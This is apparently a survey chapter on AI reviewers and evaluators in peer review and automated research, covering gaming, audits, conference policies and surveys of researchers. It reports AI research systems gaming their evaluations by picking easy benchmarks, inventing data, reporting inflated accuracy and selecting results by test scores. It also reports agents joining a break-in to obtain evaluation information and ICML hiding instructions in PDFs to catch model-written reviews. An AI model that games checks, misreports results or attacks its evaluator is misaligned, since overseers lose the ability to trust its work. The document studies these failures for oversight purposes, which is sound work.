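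Reviewers can reliably check only some of the qualities they judge. Wang and colleagues sort ten common review criteria by whether reliable evidence exists when reviewers make their decision. They consider only completeness of reporting relatively easy to check. They rate soundness, methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics as partly checkable, and novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue as not reliably checkable. This is a little too strict about novelty, since a search can sometimes find an earlier paper with the same result. But a conference that has to choose among sound papers will need judgements of significance, and authors can still write to influence those.

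Authors can also write papers to pass the checks. In a NeurIPS 2024 trial that You and colleagues mention, an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist of good practice, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications. A successful run of the code is harder to fake than a checklist answer, but an author can still supply code that reproduces every table in a badly designed study, or make only modest claims that are sure to pass.

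To deter this, You et al. suggest closely auditing a random sample of accepted papers. They say even a low audit rate would weaken the incentive to cheat, but that depends on the penalty. If organisers audit 5% of papers and always catch a fragile result, an author who cares only about the expected payoff will be deterred only if the loss from being caught is more than 19 times the gain from acceptance. You et al. also want audits to be corrective rather than punitive, with the findings published as additions to the paper. The loss of reputation may be enough to deter some authors, but such gentle audits would have to be fairly common to deter the rest.

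### Testing for manipulation before use

Baumann and colleagues recommend that conferences try to manipulate an AI reviewer themselves before relying on it. This is worth doing because some systems resist manipulation better than others. When Teo and colleagues tested several on manipulated papers, some changed their scores only slightly. An organiser who ran such a test could choose a more resistant system or decide not to use scores at all.

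A good test would be to change only the wording of papers that the model hasn't seen in training, then compare the scores before and after. The organisers would also need to score the unedited papers repeatedly, because the results from Hatzel and colleagues show that they could otherwise mistake ordinary variation for gaming. They should look at each criterion separately and count how many papers the rewording would move across the acceptance threshold.

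A reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would pass this test, so the organisers should also plant serious errors in some papers and check that the scores for rigour fall. They would also have to repeat the test after each deadline on a sample of real submissions, because authors will keep finding new ways to raise their scores.

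## AI evaluators inside automated research

In automated research, an AI evaluator can change which experiments take place, whereas authors who write to please an AI reviewer mostly change how a paper reads. One AI system proposes and runs studies, another scores them, and the score determines which studies the first system develops further. Developers can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

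Suppose a system runs ten studies and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the study's real merit plus an error by the evaluator, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The winner will score about 2.2 points above the average, but only about 1.1 points of that lead will be merit. If merit and error follow bell curves, the general rule is:

real share of the lead = variance of merit / (variance of merit + variance of error)

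Choosing from 100 studies raises the winner's expected merit to about 1.8 points above the average, but half of its lead is still error.

A fallible evaluator is better than a random choice, and its errors do limited harm if they vary from round to round. A stable preference is more dangerous. If the evaluator favours positive results, each round builds on studies it favoured in the last, and the system discards failed experiments that could have exposed a mistake. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that such evaluations often come from inside the research system. Laboratory tests give an independent answer, and so do proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof.

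### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

The first release of Sakana's AI Scientist started from code a person supplied. It generated ideas, labelled each as novel or not, ran experiments, wrote a paper and scored the paper with its Automated Reviewer. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested it on recommender systems, which suggest things like films to users.

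The system labelled several well-known ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a standard way of training on small groups of examples. Five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy but used more computing power. Several papers contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. But the novelty label affected what the system did next, and later steps could not fix an idea's lack of novelty.

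Sakana AI published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) in *Nature* a year and a half after the first release. The newer version can write its own starting code and explores a branching tree of experiments. GPT-4o helps choose which branches to extend and inspects the graphs, where an unclear label can be enough for the system to mark an experiment as faulty. At the end of each of four stages, an AI evaluator picks one experiment for the next stage to build on.

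The Automated Reviewer reads only the finished paper. It writes five reviews based on NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues also used its scores to compare versions of the AI Scientist, and found that newer models and more computing power produced higher-scoring papers. If developers use these scores to choose designs, what the reviewer scores highly can shape the system even when developers don't train the system on the scores.

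On ICLR papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The 2021 NeurIPS committees had the same balanced accuracy when judged against each other, but with the two error rates reversed. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees, and rejected 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52%. These rates imply that it accepted about two-thirds of a sample in which the conference had accepted 44%.

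Lu and colleagues report that the AI evaluator beat the human committees on F1 score, 0.67 to 0.49. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every paper in the sample would have scored 0.61. The human score also comes from a conference that accepted a much smaller share of its papers, which tends to lower F1.

Leniency matters more when most papers are weak. If 5% of a system's papers deserved acceptance and the Automated Reviewer's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the papers it accepted would deserve acceptance.

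With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from human reviewers, which would probably have been enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so this result is weak evidence about how well the system's own evaluators select outputs. The team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

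### Faults that a finished paper hides

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

The researchers tested whether the systems chose easy benchmarks by offering them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names. When the AI Scientist could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82% of runs it took the first four on the list.

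In another test, the researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported an accuracy of 97% or more after using only part of the supplied data or making up its own. The papers did not always disclose this.

The fourth fault is most closely tied to the evaluator. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using validation data and look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal evaluator five candidate studies, then reversed the order of their test scores and left everything else unchanged. After the reversal, the AI Scientist's evaluator chose the candidate with the best validation results in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the candidate with the worst in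 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's evaluator shifted in the same direction, but less.

The evaluator sees test scores while it is still choosing what to pursue, so the final paper reports a result that the system selected partly because it got lucky on the test. This is a fault even though a careful researcher might also distrust a method that did well in validation and badly on the test.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they asked a Gemini model to examine 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

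| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

A stronger model might get more out of the paper, but it can't find a discarded experiment that the paper never mentions. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of automated research. The audit still needs improvement, because even with the logs and code it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the warnings would be right. The researchers also inserted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, and faults that arise naturally may leave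 less evidence.

### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

The October 2025 Agents4Science conference required every paper to have an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

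All three models followed the same instructions, which the organisers had refined on past ICLR papers to bring the scores closer to human ones. Even so, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. A 6 from Gemini could therefore move a paper into the next round even if the other two models each gave it a 3.

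Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but its human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper reported only the good results. All three AI reviewers did notice that another paper's abstract contradicted its contents.

The measured gaps may be larger than for a typical submission, because the experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly. Nobody compared human and AI opinions of the other 174 papers, so we don't know how much good work the conference's AI reviewers rejected. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions.

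### When the evaluator is right and the agent doesn't improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The submissions' original authors, who knew the questions best, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

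The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They also abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the budget for model use.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds, so flattery was not the problem. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Rewarding agents for higher review scores might push them to address the objections properly, but it might also teach them which caveats satisfy the reviewer.

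Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already chosen their own approach to the question and knew that AI had written the work. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues also explain that a conference acceptance can mislead because papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

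### Research on AI safety

A flattering evaluator probably does the most harm in research on AI safety. Users will soon notice that a wrongly praised image classifier works badly. But if the evaluator wrongly praises a test for dangerous behaviour, a company may release a system because the test found nothing, and the failure may appear only in the rare situation the test was meant to cover. The evaluator may also share a weakness with the system under study, particularly if both come from the same family of models.

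The Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems act as people intend, gives AI a limited role at first. Its organisers are building a tool that flags problems an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two of the paper. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors automatically, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit. Reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

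These plans make flattery less dangerous, because an editor can check a specific error more easily than general praise. They help less in judging whether a safety test measures the right thing. The organisers note that alignment research has few settled conventions, so integrity checks built for clinical trials or standard machine-learning benchmarks would not transfer well. The journal expects few submissions at first, which would let editors audit the AI's work by hand.

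The organisers also mention Mirror, an automated journal in which language models do all the research and writing about how language models work. They don't endorse it, but ask whether readers find it valuable.

### Rules for a community of AI researchers

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that making each agent reliable is not enough, because the rules agents work under also affect what they produce together. It proposes seven principles, drawn mainly from studies of how people cooperate and build knowledge.

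| Principle | Application to automated research |
|---|---|
| Shared work | Whoever submits papers must also supply adequate reviews |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness separately from significance |
| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their opinions before seeing others' |
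| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and updates the standing of published claims |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods |
| Learning | Researchers compare sets of rules by experiment and revise them |

Independent views matter most when AI systems write and review papers in a closed loop. If the systems share training data and blind spots, their agreement adds little evidence that a result is correct. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, lists accumulating systematic errors in such loops among the main risks of AI-driven science. If 5% of accepted results are wrong and each study depends on the one before, a chain of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one wrong result. Jeannot also worries that institutions will train fewer scientists once machines do the work, which would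 leave fewer people able to notice the errors.

Törnberg describes how, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI joined a break-in at the company Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation. Research agents might likewise attack their evaluator, so its operators should keep its code and answers out of the agents' reach.

The seven principles are still proposals. Törnberg warns that a duty to review could produce superficial reviews, and that rules designed for people may work differently for agents that can be copied or replaced. But researchers can run the same population of AI agents under two sets of rules and compare the results. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies several of the principles, but reports no results from it yet.

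### Checks from outside the loop

Each field needs a check whose result doesn't depend on what an AI evaluator thinks of the paper.

| Field | Outside check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof assistant confirms a formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what the author intended, and whether it matters |
| Machine learning | Another team runs the code on data the system has never had access to | Whether the benchmark measures anything useful |
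| Laboratory science | An independent laboratory repeats the experiment | Whether the explanation of the effect is right |
| Astronomy and epidemiology | Researchers record a prediction before the data arrive | Whether it succeeded for the stated reason |
| Social science | Another team repeats the study with new participants or records | Whether the finding holds in other places and periods |
| AI safety | Testers secretly give a model a known flaw and see if the method finds it | Whether the method would find flaws that arise naturally |

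Results are easiest to check in mathematics, once someone has written the proof in a formal language. Checking takes longer in laboratory science, but some systems already include this step. Luo and colleagues describe Robin, which proposes possible drugs, while human researchers run the experiments and return the results.

Checking every result would remove much of the speed that makes automated research attractive, so an operator could check a random sample. The sample should include studies that the evaluator rejected. Agents4Science did not send such studies to its human experts. Suppose independent teams repeat 50 studies with high scores and 50 with low ones. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second replicate, the score contains information about rigour. If the rates are about the same, the operator should stop using the score to select studies.

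The research system must not have access to the outcomes of these checks while it is still choosing what to pursue. Otherwise it could select studies because they passed, as the AI Scientist's evaluator did with test scores, and the operator would need a new check to tell which results were sound.

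## Who sets the criteria and answers for the verdict

A replication or a formal proof can show that an AI evaluator judged a paper correctly, but not whether the evaluator should have been the judge. Some researchers would object to AI reviews even if the reviews were accurate.

### Objections that accuracy would not answer

In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes a peer as someone who lives in the same world of argument as the author, cares whether a finding is true, listens to a reply and feels embarrassed when wrong. Accepting a paper means saying that it belongs in a field's shared conversation, and on this view only a participant can say so. Bhardwaj also argues that language models understand nothing they read. Evidence about their performance could weaken that claim, but the argument about membership doesn't depend on it.

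Ordinary reviewing often falls short of this picture, since journal referees rarely confer and many authors never learn who judged them. A gap in a proof is also a gap regardless of who finds it, so the objection has little force against using a model to check for errors. It has much more force against letting a model decide what deserves a field's attention. Some reviewers share the objection. When Dudík and colleagues asked people who had not used a language model at ICML 2026 why they hadn't, 12% of the reviewers and 22% of the area chairs said that reviewing is a job for people.

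Even an accurate system will sometimes reject a paper for a bad reason, and someone has to answer for that. Bhardwaj warns that when nobody is clearly responsible for a judgement, the editor, the publisher and the vendor can all disclaim it. One solution is to make a particular person responsible, as ICLR does by holding reviewers responsible for whatever their models write. This can work for a reviewer with four papers, but it could hardly work for the AAAI pilot, whose organisers couldn't have read all 22,977 AI reviews. Naming someone helps authors only if that person has time to examine a complaint and power to change the decision.

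Human reviewing doesn't set a high standard of accountability either. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed people involved in ICLR 2025 for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. In the survey comments, 40 respondents asked for more accountability from reviewers, and 61 wanted conferences to reveal reviewers' names, at least those of the worst offenders.

Confidentiality matters because authors share unpublished ideas on the understanding that few people will see them. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a commercial system, the company may store it or train on it, and an accurate review doesn't undo that. A venue can avoid most of this risk by running a model on its own machines or signing a contract that forbids storage and training. Leaving the choice of tool to reviewers is less safe. Of the tools for which ICML reviewers in the survey specified their type of access,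 only 16% came with a workplace or university licence.

The risk of a leak also depends on the venue. ICLR publishes every submission at the start of review, so a reviewer's model can leak little. A grant application, however, may describe experiments that nobody will run for two years. Many authors still value privacy, and only 27% of respondents to the survey by Rao and colleagues wanted conferences to publish rejected manuscripts.

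Reviewers who let a model look for flaws may also lose skill, because they get less practice at finding flaws themselves. Eventually they may be unable to check the model or hear an appeal against it. Younger researchers would lose one of the ways they learn a subject. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill in peer review, and Dudík and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of work with conflicting results. The skill at risk is also limited, since reviewers miss many of the errors planted in papers to test them.

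In *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, Jacobson (2025) proposes a trial in which reviewers see an AI review only after finishing their own. As a permanent rule, this would preserve the practice of reviewers writing their own reviews but give up most of the time that AI could save.

The remaining objection is about who controls the standard, since someone has to choose it even if a model applies it perfectly. Verma points out that the preferences of vendors and their annotators shape a model before any conference writes a prompt. Jacobson cites the repeated reprogramming of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a sign that such systems are no more neutral than people. A small change in how a model treats unusual methods could affect thousands of papers, and researchers would then choose projects to suit the change. Machine-learning conferences also have a conflict of interest,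 because many of the papers they judge are about the vendors' own products.

Editors already have the power to set criteria, and they rarely write their preferences down. A published prompt is easier to contest than an editor's taste. But outsiders can't inspect a vendor's training as they can a prompt, and changing journals does little for an author if both use the same model. A venue could limit a vendor's influence by running a sample of papers through another vendor's model and having people examine the cases where the verdicts differ.

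### What researchers say they want

Surveys of researchers give a mixed picture, partly because they ask different questions. Rao and colleagues asked whether conferences should provide official AI reviews to supplement human ones. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports a poll of physical scientists on the effect they expected generative AI to have on peer review. Dudík and colleagues asked ICML's reviewers and chairs whether the conference should consider a pilot of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones.

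| Survey | Answers to the question | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, official AI reviews | 2,346 | 4,102 people began the survey and 2,385 finished | 44% in favour, 56% against |
| IOP Publishing, expected effect of AI | 343 | No response rate given | 41% positive, 22% neutral, 37% negative |
| IOP Publishing, AI-written review of one's own paper | 345 | No response rate given | 57% would be unhappy, 19% would not |
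| Dudík, pilot of AI reviews at ICML | 1,457 | About 7% of those eligible | 54% in favour, 30% against, 16% unsure |

The IOP poll is a poor measure of approval, because someone can expect AI to improve peer review in general and still not want it to review their own paper. Opinion also depends on how much the AI does. The share who would be unhappy was 42%, rather than 57%, when a reviewer used AI only to add to a report.

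Support looks higher at ICML than at ICLR, but the ICML question was about a pilot and included an opt-in service for authors as an option. Only 22% of ICML respondents wanted AI reviews for every submission. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026) reports similar views at an astronomy journal, where respondents supported AI that assists reviewers without replacing them but strongly opposed using it throughout the editorial process.

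None of these figures gives a reliable estimate for a whole field. If 7% of people answer and 54% of them approve, the true approval rate could in principle be anywhere from 4% to 97%. The extremes are implausible, but people with strong views are more likely to respond.

### The ban at ICML 2026

ICML's organisers also used surveys to write their rules. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain that they first wrote to 1,100 past reviewers, of whom 150 (14%) replied. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not among the options. The organisers added that option and wrote to another 500 people, of whom 74 (15%) replied. About half of these respondents said they would require a ban as authors. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use a model.

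The conference therefore adopted two policies. The conservative one banned language models, and the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, but no reviewer who preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs, a technique that conferences forbid authors to use. The instructions told any language model that read the file to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. People checked every match. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers under the ban had submitted 795 reviews with confirmed matches. The researchers estimate the chance of even one false match at 1 in 10,000. Of the 506 reviewers, 398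 were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398.

The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the whole exercise a farce. It mocks basing a policy on 74 replies and argues that every new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and so easier to automate.

The criticism of the survey is partly right. When authors had to choose, they required the ban for only 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers, and only 16% of reviewers preferred it. But the organisers used the survey mainly to show that opinion was divided, and then let people choose for themselves, so the error did limited harm.

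The penalty is harder to defend. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject a negligent reviewer's papers "regardless of the merit of the submission". Co-authors who had broken no rule therefore lost their papers too, although ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them.

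The method also caught mainly careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. The 506 reviewers it caught were about 4.5% of those under the ban, but in the later survey 22.5% admitted using a model. The survey excluded people ICML had already caught, so if the respondents were typical, the hidden phrases exposed fewer than one in five of those who broke the rule.

One argument for the penalty is that the reviewers had agreed to the ban and authors had relied on that agreement. Agarwal and colleagues defend the penalty as a way to protect trust, and do not claim that the flagged reviews were bad.

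It would have been hard to show that the ban improved decisions. Dudík and colleagues describe an experiment in which ICML took papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them from the permissive policy to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of those it left under the permissive policy.

This doesn't rule out an effect of language models on reviews, because the policies changed behaviour only modestly. In a separate comparison of randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. Scores for the same paper were almost identical, but the data are compatible with an average difference of up to 0.07 points. If a 0.07-point difference came entirely from the 13% of reviews that the policy changed, those reviews would have shifted by an average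 of more than half a point on a six-point scale.

In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also reserves the right to reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers, but it first tells them what is wrong with their reviews and asks them to fix it. Penalising reviewers for bad reviews makes more sense than penalising them for using a tool, because organisers can seldom prove that they used it.

### Current rules at conferences, journals and funders

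*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* classifies the rules that 111 leading venues had for reviewers in May 2026.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs AI reviewing itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The study attributes the stricter rules in medicine to the field's more developed publication ethics, in particular the recommendations that most medical journals follow. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use of AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. The sample includes only highly ranked venues, and the ICML case shows that written rules do not reliably predict what reviewers do.

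Venues that permit the same uses of AI can still differ on whether reviewers may share a manuscript with a model. According to Dudík and colleagues, *Nature* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) both let reviewers use AI only for help with language. ACM forbids them to share any of the paper's content with a language model, while *Nature* forbids this only for "unsecured or public AI tools". ACL Rolling Review also permits tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 did not prohibit particular uses, but required reviewers to disclose any use, even a cosmetic one. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with "unsanctioned" models, which still allows them to use models that the conference supplies, as in its 2026 experiment.

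Funders have even more reason for caution, because an application contains plans a competitor could copy. In June 2023 the NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite the NIH as a source of the concern that commercial AI systems should not receive confidential research. That concern alone would not rule out a model that the agency ran on its own computers.

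Most of these rules cover how individual reviewers use a model. A venue that runs its own AI reviewer also needs rules about who writes its instructions, who can change them and who hears complaints.

### Three ways to divide the work

A venue could let AI check papers and leave the judgement to people. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer that assesses only soundness. This protects rigour if experts confirm the AI's warnings, and it leaves novelty and significance to people in the field. It saves less time than the alternatives, but it may suit reviewers best. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that ICLR reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

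AI could instead act as an arbiter between author and reviewer. Suppose a reviewer says a study has no control group, and the authors reply that they describe one in an appendix. A model could find the passage and show it to the area chair. Overworked chairs may miss such replies, so this check would help keep the process fair. It would also make feedback more useful by exposing mistaken criticisms. Arbitration would work badly if the reviewer accepted every fact but thought the result unimportant. A ruling on importance would only replace the reviewer's priorities with the model's, so a venue should restrict the arbiter to claims it can support with a quotation or a calculation.

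The third option is to let AI make the first decision and give authors a right of appeal to a person. This improves timeliness the most, but appeals correct only wrongful rejections. Suppose 250 of 1,000 submissions deserve acceptance, and the AI reviewer is wrong about 10% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones. It rejects 25 good papers, whose authors can appeal, and accepts 75 weak ones, whose authors have no reason to. If half of all rejected authors appeal, people must still read 350 papers, and the 75 weak papers are accepted without a person reading them.

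Appeals can also be unfair if confident authors with experienced colleagues use them more often. A venue could reduce both problems by sending human reviewers a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances and uncontested rejections.

| Division of labour | Aims it protects best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks, people judge | Rigour, novelty and significance | Reviewers spend their time on false alarms |
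| AI arbitrates between author and reviewer | Fair procedure and useful feedback | The model rules on matters of opinion |
| AI decides, people hear appeals | Timeliness | Weak papers get in, and hesitant authors lose out |

Public trust depends on how honestly the venue describes the arrangement. Readers who see "peer-reviewed" will probably assume an expert read the paper, so a journal that uses the third option should state on each paper whether one did.

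### How a community could set and revise its criteria

A venue can build on existing criteria. ICML defines soundness, presentation, significance and originality in its 2026 review form, and tells reviewers that a sound paper may make only a modest contribution. NeurIPS asks authors to label their papers as, for example, theory, a negative result or a risky idea with preliminary evidence, and gives reviewers guidance on how to apply the criteria to each type. An AI reviewer could follow the same distinctions to avoid marking down a negative result for failing to improve on earlier methods.

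The people who set the criteria should include some who rarely volunteer. A venue could draw a panel at random from its authors, reviewers and readers, and reserve places for small subfields that a majority might neglect. The panel would learn more from comparing real pairs of past papers than from asking in the abstract whether rigour matters more than novelty. It would also learn from seeing which decisions change under each proposed set of minimum standards and weights.

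The venue would then publish the criteria before authors start writing, and keep them and the model fixed until it has made its decisions. It should also name the person who can suspend the system. After each round, the panel would look at successful appeals, the random sample of human checks and any subfield whose acceptance rate had changed sharply. The vendor could advise on what its model can do, but should have no vote on what the venue values. Survey respondents also need to be able to suggest options, since respondents to ICML's first survey proposed the complete ban.

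### What studies of values would have to ask

Existing surveys mostly measure whether people approve of AI in peer review. Someone who disapproves may think that AI reviews are inaccurate, or may object to them even if they were accurate. To separate these reasons, researchers could ask respondents to choose between two systems and vary the details. One system might use human reviewers, take four months and miss 60% of serious errors, while the other uses AI, takes two weeks and misses 30%. People who still choose the human system when the AI misses only 5% evidently care about something other than accuracy. Researchers could then add a human appeal or a guarantee of confidentiality to the AI system to see whether either meets their objection.

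Each group also needs its own questions. Researchers could ask authors which errors they would accept in return for a faster decision. They should ask both before and after authors learn the result, since a rejection may change the answer. They could ask reviewers which parts of reviewing teach them something and which they would gladly give up, and ask editors which AI judgements they would defend to an angry author under their own names.

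Surveys of researchers leave out the public, although patients and taxpayers also depend on the outcome of peer review. A study could ask them what they think "peer-reviewed" means, then show them the same medical finding with different accounts of who checked it and ask how much they would rely on it. Their answers could influence how much evidence a medical journal requires before it publishes a claim that affects treatment, though they shouldn't decide whether a proof is correct.

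These studies should invite a random sample and follow up with people who don't reply. Where possible, they should also record real choices. ICML learned more about demand for a ban from 23,918 papers, whose authors were bound by their answers, than from 74 survey replies.
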